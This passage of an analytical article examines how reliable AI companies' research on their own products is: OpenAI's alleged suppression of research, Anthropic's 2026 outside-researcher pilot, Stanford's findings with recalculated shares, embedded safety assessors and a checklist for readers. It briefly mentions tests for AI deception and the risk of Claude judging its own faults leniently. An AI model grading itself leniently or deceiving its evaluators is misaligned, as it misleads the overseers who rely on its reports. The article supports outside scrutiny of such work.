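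OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that this work covered possible disruption as well as benefits. In an internal message, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution" and people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes. That could mean OpenAI should fix the problems it finds, or weigh the consequences before publishing them.

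Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI withheld sound findings or judged some drafts too weak to release, because none of the studies it allegedly held back is public. OpenAI has published some uncomfortable figures, including its estimates of how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis.

The reporting line matters whichever account is right. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who is known for political damage control. The people who measure the company's effect on the public are therefore overseen by an executive whose job is to protect its reputation. Miles Brundage, who led a team that included economic researchers, had already complained when leaving in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on important topics. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI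 was disbanding the team and moving its staff elsewhere.

### The case for company research

Only AI companies hold a full record of how people use their products, so the public would know much less without their research. In its research agenda for the Anthropic Institute, its in-house group studying AI's effects on society, Anthropic (2026) argues that studying those effects requires close contact with frontier AI, as safety research does. It promises to release more detailed usage data more often. It also says the institute's findings will influence the company's own decisions, which would give it a reason to want accurate figures.

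Anthropic has also published material that weakens its own main findings. It has released prompts and datasets, and its appendices describe many of the faults discussed in earlier sections. Two months after Anthropic estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, Appel and colleagues lowered the figure to 1.2 or 1.0 to account for failed tasks. A company that published only the first estimate would have given critics less evidence to use against it, so readers who judge companies by the number of flaws they admit will trust the most open ones least.

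A company that is open about its method still chooses the question it studies. In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders choose their own questions, then wrote that they had pursued research "we would not have thought to design ourselves".

### How the 2026 pilot worked

Anthropic believes its pilot was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The partners were METR, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. Anthropic chose them for their expertise, and also because it already had relationships with them and trusted them to handle the problems of a pilot.

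The partnerships began in February 2026. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic helped adapt them for Anthropic Insights. Anthropic says it assessed the proposals for legal risk but didn't steer them toward flattering results. After trials on WildChat, the groups could revise their questions once more before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions.

Anthropic then ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations for each group, from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford got results from Claude.ai, and METR got results from Claude Code. All the conversations came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, not Team, Enterprise or API customers. METR's sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It covered the period around a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after.

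No outside researcher saw any raw text from Claude users. Anthropic paid for the runs, and its staff read every open-ended group description before sharing it. They redacted or removed 1.8% of the groups for METR, 1.9% for Stanford and 3.33% for Oxford. These groups contained 3% to 4.3% of each study's conversations. Anthropic says it shared most descriptions of misuse and held back those that explained how users got around its safeguards. Stanford's paper instead describes the removal of conversations that broke Anthropic's usage policies, which would leave most misuse out of the released data.

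The partners had about 60 days to analyze the results and share a draft. Anthropic could review their work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Accuracy is the most open to interpretation. Anthropic says it asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its tool, and that the findings are the researchers' own. The agreements let the partners publish results inconvenient for Anthropic.

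Anthropic has since released the exact outputs that the partners received. Before doing so, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They couldn't, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially. That will protect privacy but also remove more of the rare uses, which could include harmful ones.

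### What Stanford found

Of the three studies, only Stanford's has a finished paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which examines what work people bring to Claude, how much control they keep, and where the collaboration runs into trouble. METR has preliminary results on time savings, and Oxford has early results on users' feelings.

Claude sorted tasks into four levels according to how easily the user could undo the result, who would see it, and how much damage a mistake could do. The lowest level covers throwaway work such as personal notes, and the second covers internal work with moderate stakes. The third, "consequential", covers tasks that affect outsiders or are hard to undo. The fourth, "high-stakes", includes regulatory filings and contracts. About 24% of conversations about legal and financial questions were high-stakes, the highest share of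 any subject.

The published percentages don't all have the same denominator. The last column below recalculates them as shares of all 249,834 conversations.

| Finding | Published share | Share of what | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential or high-stakes task | 56% | Conversations with a task to assess | About 37% |
| High-stakes task | 12% | Conversations with a task to assess | About 8% |
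| Claude teaches the user | 67% | Conversations in which the user is trying to learn | About 47% |
| User leads and Claude assists | 72% | Nearly all conversations | About 71% |
| Something slows the user down | 49.7% | All conversations | 49.7% |
| User actively tries to fix the problem | 78.7% | Conversations with a problem | About 39% |

In its summary, Anthropic wrote that "over half of Claude conversations" involved consequential tasks. That share excludes the 34% of conversations with no task that Claude could assess, and the share of all conversations is about 37%. The summary's heading refers to "high-stakes work", but only about 8% of conversations reached that level. The "consequential" level can include a client email that needs careful wording. This may just be loose writing, since Stanford's own abstract similarly gives the 67% for teaching as a share of "conversations". Readers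 can correct both figures because the paper gives the counts.

Claude also answered a separate question about whether each conversation involved a high-stakes task. It said yes for 7.8% of them, almost exactly the share implied by the four-level scale. This is a small test of reliability, but both questions used the same definition, so Claude could have made the same mistake in both.

People kept more control over some tasks than others. Claude worked with little or no human direction in 58.7% of conversations about making slide decks, but in only 4.9% of those about personal medical questions. The chat format helps explain the overall figure of 72%. The user starts the conversation, replies to each answer and decides when to stop, so a judge will usually find that a person is leading. Agents work longer without a person, and Shao and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to products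 such as Claude Code.

The paper also concludes that people engage more as the stakes rise. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for throwaway tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share in which users took Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. These figures fit that conclusion, but a longer conversation also gives the judge more chances to detect a user's changes. Someone who copies a short draft into a word processor and rewrites it there would appear to have used it unchanged.

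In the paper, "friction" means anything that slows a user down, including an unclear request or a wrong answer. Claude traced 19.4% of these cases to the user, 38.6% to the model, and 42.0% to both, typically a vague request that the model misread. Claude also judged that challenging the model's reasoning led to a productive outcome 81.5% of the time. That doesn't show that users should challenge the model more often, since people may challenge it mainly when they know enough to see the mistake.

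### What the partners couldn't check

The researchers in the pilot independently chose their questions, interpreted the results and drew their conclusions. Anthropic still decided which customers to include and what data to share, and Claude still made every judgment about the conversations, including whether the user or Claude was at fault for a problem. If Claude judged itself leniently, it would blame users too often. Anthropic has observed that its tool can be harsh, which would lead it to blame Claude too often. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which error is larger.

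Stanford's own checks were limited. For each question, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations themselves and compared their answers with Claude Haiku 4.5's. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the team revised the prompts until all the answers matched. Because the team used the same ten conversations throughout, the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Even ten correct answers out of ten on new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%.

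The researchers then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers spread across the categories. They used normalized entropy:

H_norm = H / log K,

where H is the entropy (unevenness lowers it) and K is the number of categories. The measure is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all the labels are equally common. Task criticality scored 0.75. This check can reveal a question that always gets the same answer, but it can't measure accuracy, because a judge that chose labels at random would score 1. Shao and colleagues expect that Claude mislabelled "a small number" of conversations, but they had no way to count them.

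Two further checks are possible without showing anyone private text. Stanford published its prompts, so other researchers can use them to label public chats with another company's model and compare the labels. Anthropic could also run a downloadable model over the original sample on its own servers and release the second set of totals.

Anthropic hopes to expand the program, so a group that wants to take part again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic has invited other researchers to express interest, and letting an outside panel choose among them would reduce that pressure.

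### Other ways for outsiders to get evidence

Public collections such as WildChat allow anyone to read the conversations, replace the judge and repeat the analysis. Their weakness is the unrepresentative sample.

Donated conversations have a similar weakness, but researchers can link them to later outcomes, as they did with the code in SWE-chat. They could also ask donors weeks later whether they followed a chatbot's advice. Companies could make donated data more useful by publishing basic statistics on their own traffic, such as the mix of languages, subjects and conversation lengths. Researchers could then weight the donations to match, though this wouldn't correct for what donors withhold.

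The newest form of outside access places outside staff inside the company. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers the AI research groups METR, Transluce, Apollo Research, and Goodfire.

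OpenAI's assessors will focus mainly on safety, examining whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behavior such as deception. Checking how much time ChatGPT saves, or how many users it harms, would require a separate assessment.

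METR has come closest to checking an economic claim, by studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could tell readers that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it, but readers can't check most of the key evidence themselves.

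That verdict can still be critical. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR worked with Anthropic on the usage pilot during the same period, so the relationship evidently didn't prevent it from criticizing the company.

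OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are more restrictive than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

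*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Similar terms would suit a study of usage data. An assessor inside the company could see which prompts the staff had rejected and which studies they had shelved, which an outsider can't learn from a published report. A company could also announce each study and its main question before running it, so readers would notice if the results never appeared.

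### A checklist for readers

These questions apply to any company's report on the effects of its own AI. A figure is harder to rely on when an answer is missing, though it may still be correct.

1. Who chose the question? Think of a closely related one, such as how long this user would have needed instead of a professional, and consider how the answer might differ.
2. Which products, customers and dates does the sample cover? A finding about individual accounts in April may not hold for businesses, or for December.
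3. What is each percentage a share of? If the report gives counts, recalculate the figure as a share of all conversations.
4. Which model was the judge, and has it changed since the last report? If it has, look for old conversations that the new judge has relabelled.
5. Does the report print the full prompt, and could the judge answer "none" or "not applicable"?
6. Did people label some of the same kind of conversations without seeing the judge's answers? Ten public chats are a trial run, and a few hundred randomly chosen ones are a test.
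7. Does anything outside the transcript support the result, such as recorded hours, saved code or a later interview?
8. How far does the headline move under another reasonable prompt or method? A single number with no range may be one of several that the company calculated.
9. What did the company remove before publication, and can the researchers say what was missing?
10. Could the researchers have published the opposite result? A contract that protects this right is good evidence, and a record of unwelcome findings is better.
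11. Who would benefit if the figure were twice as large, and who if it were half? If the company could gain either way, go back to the choices behind the figure.
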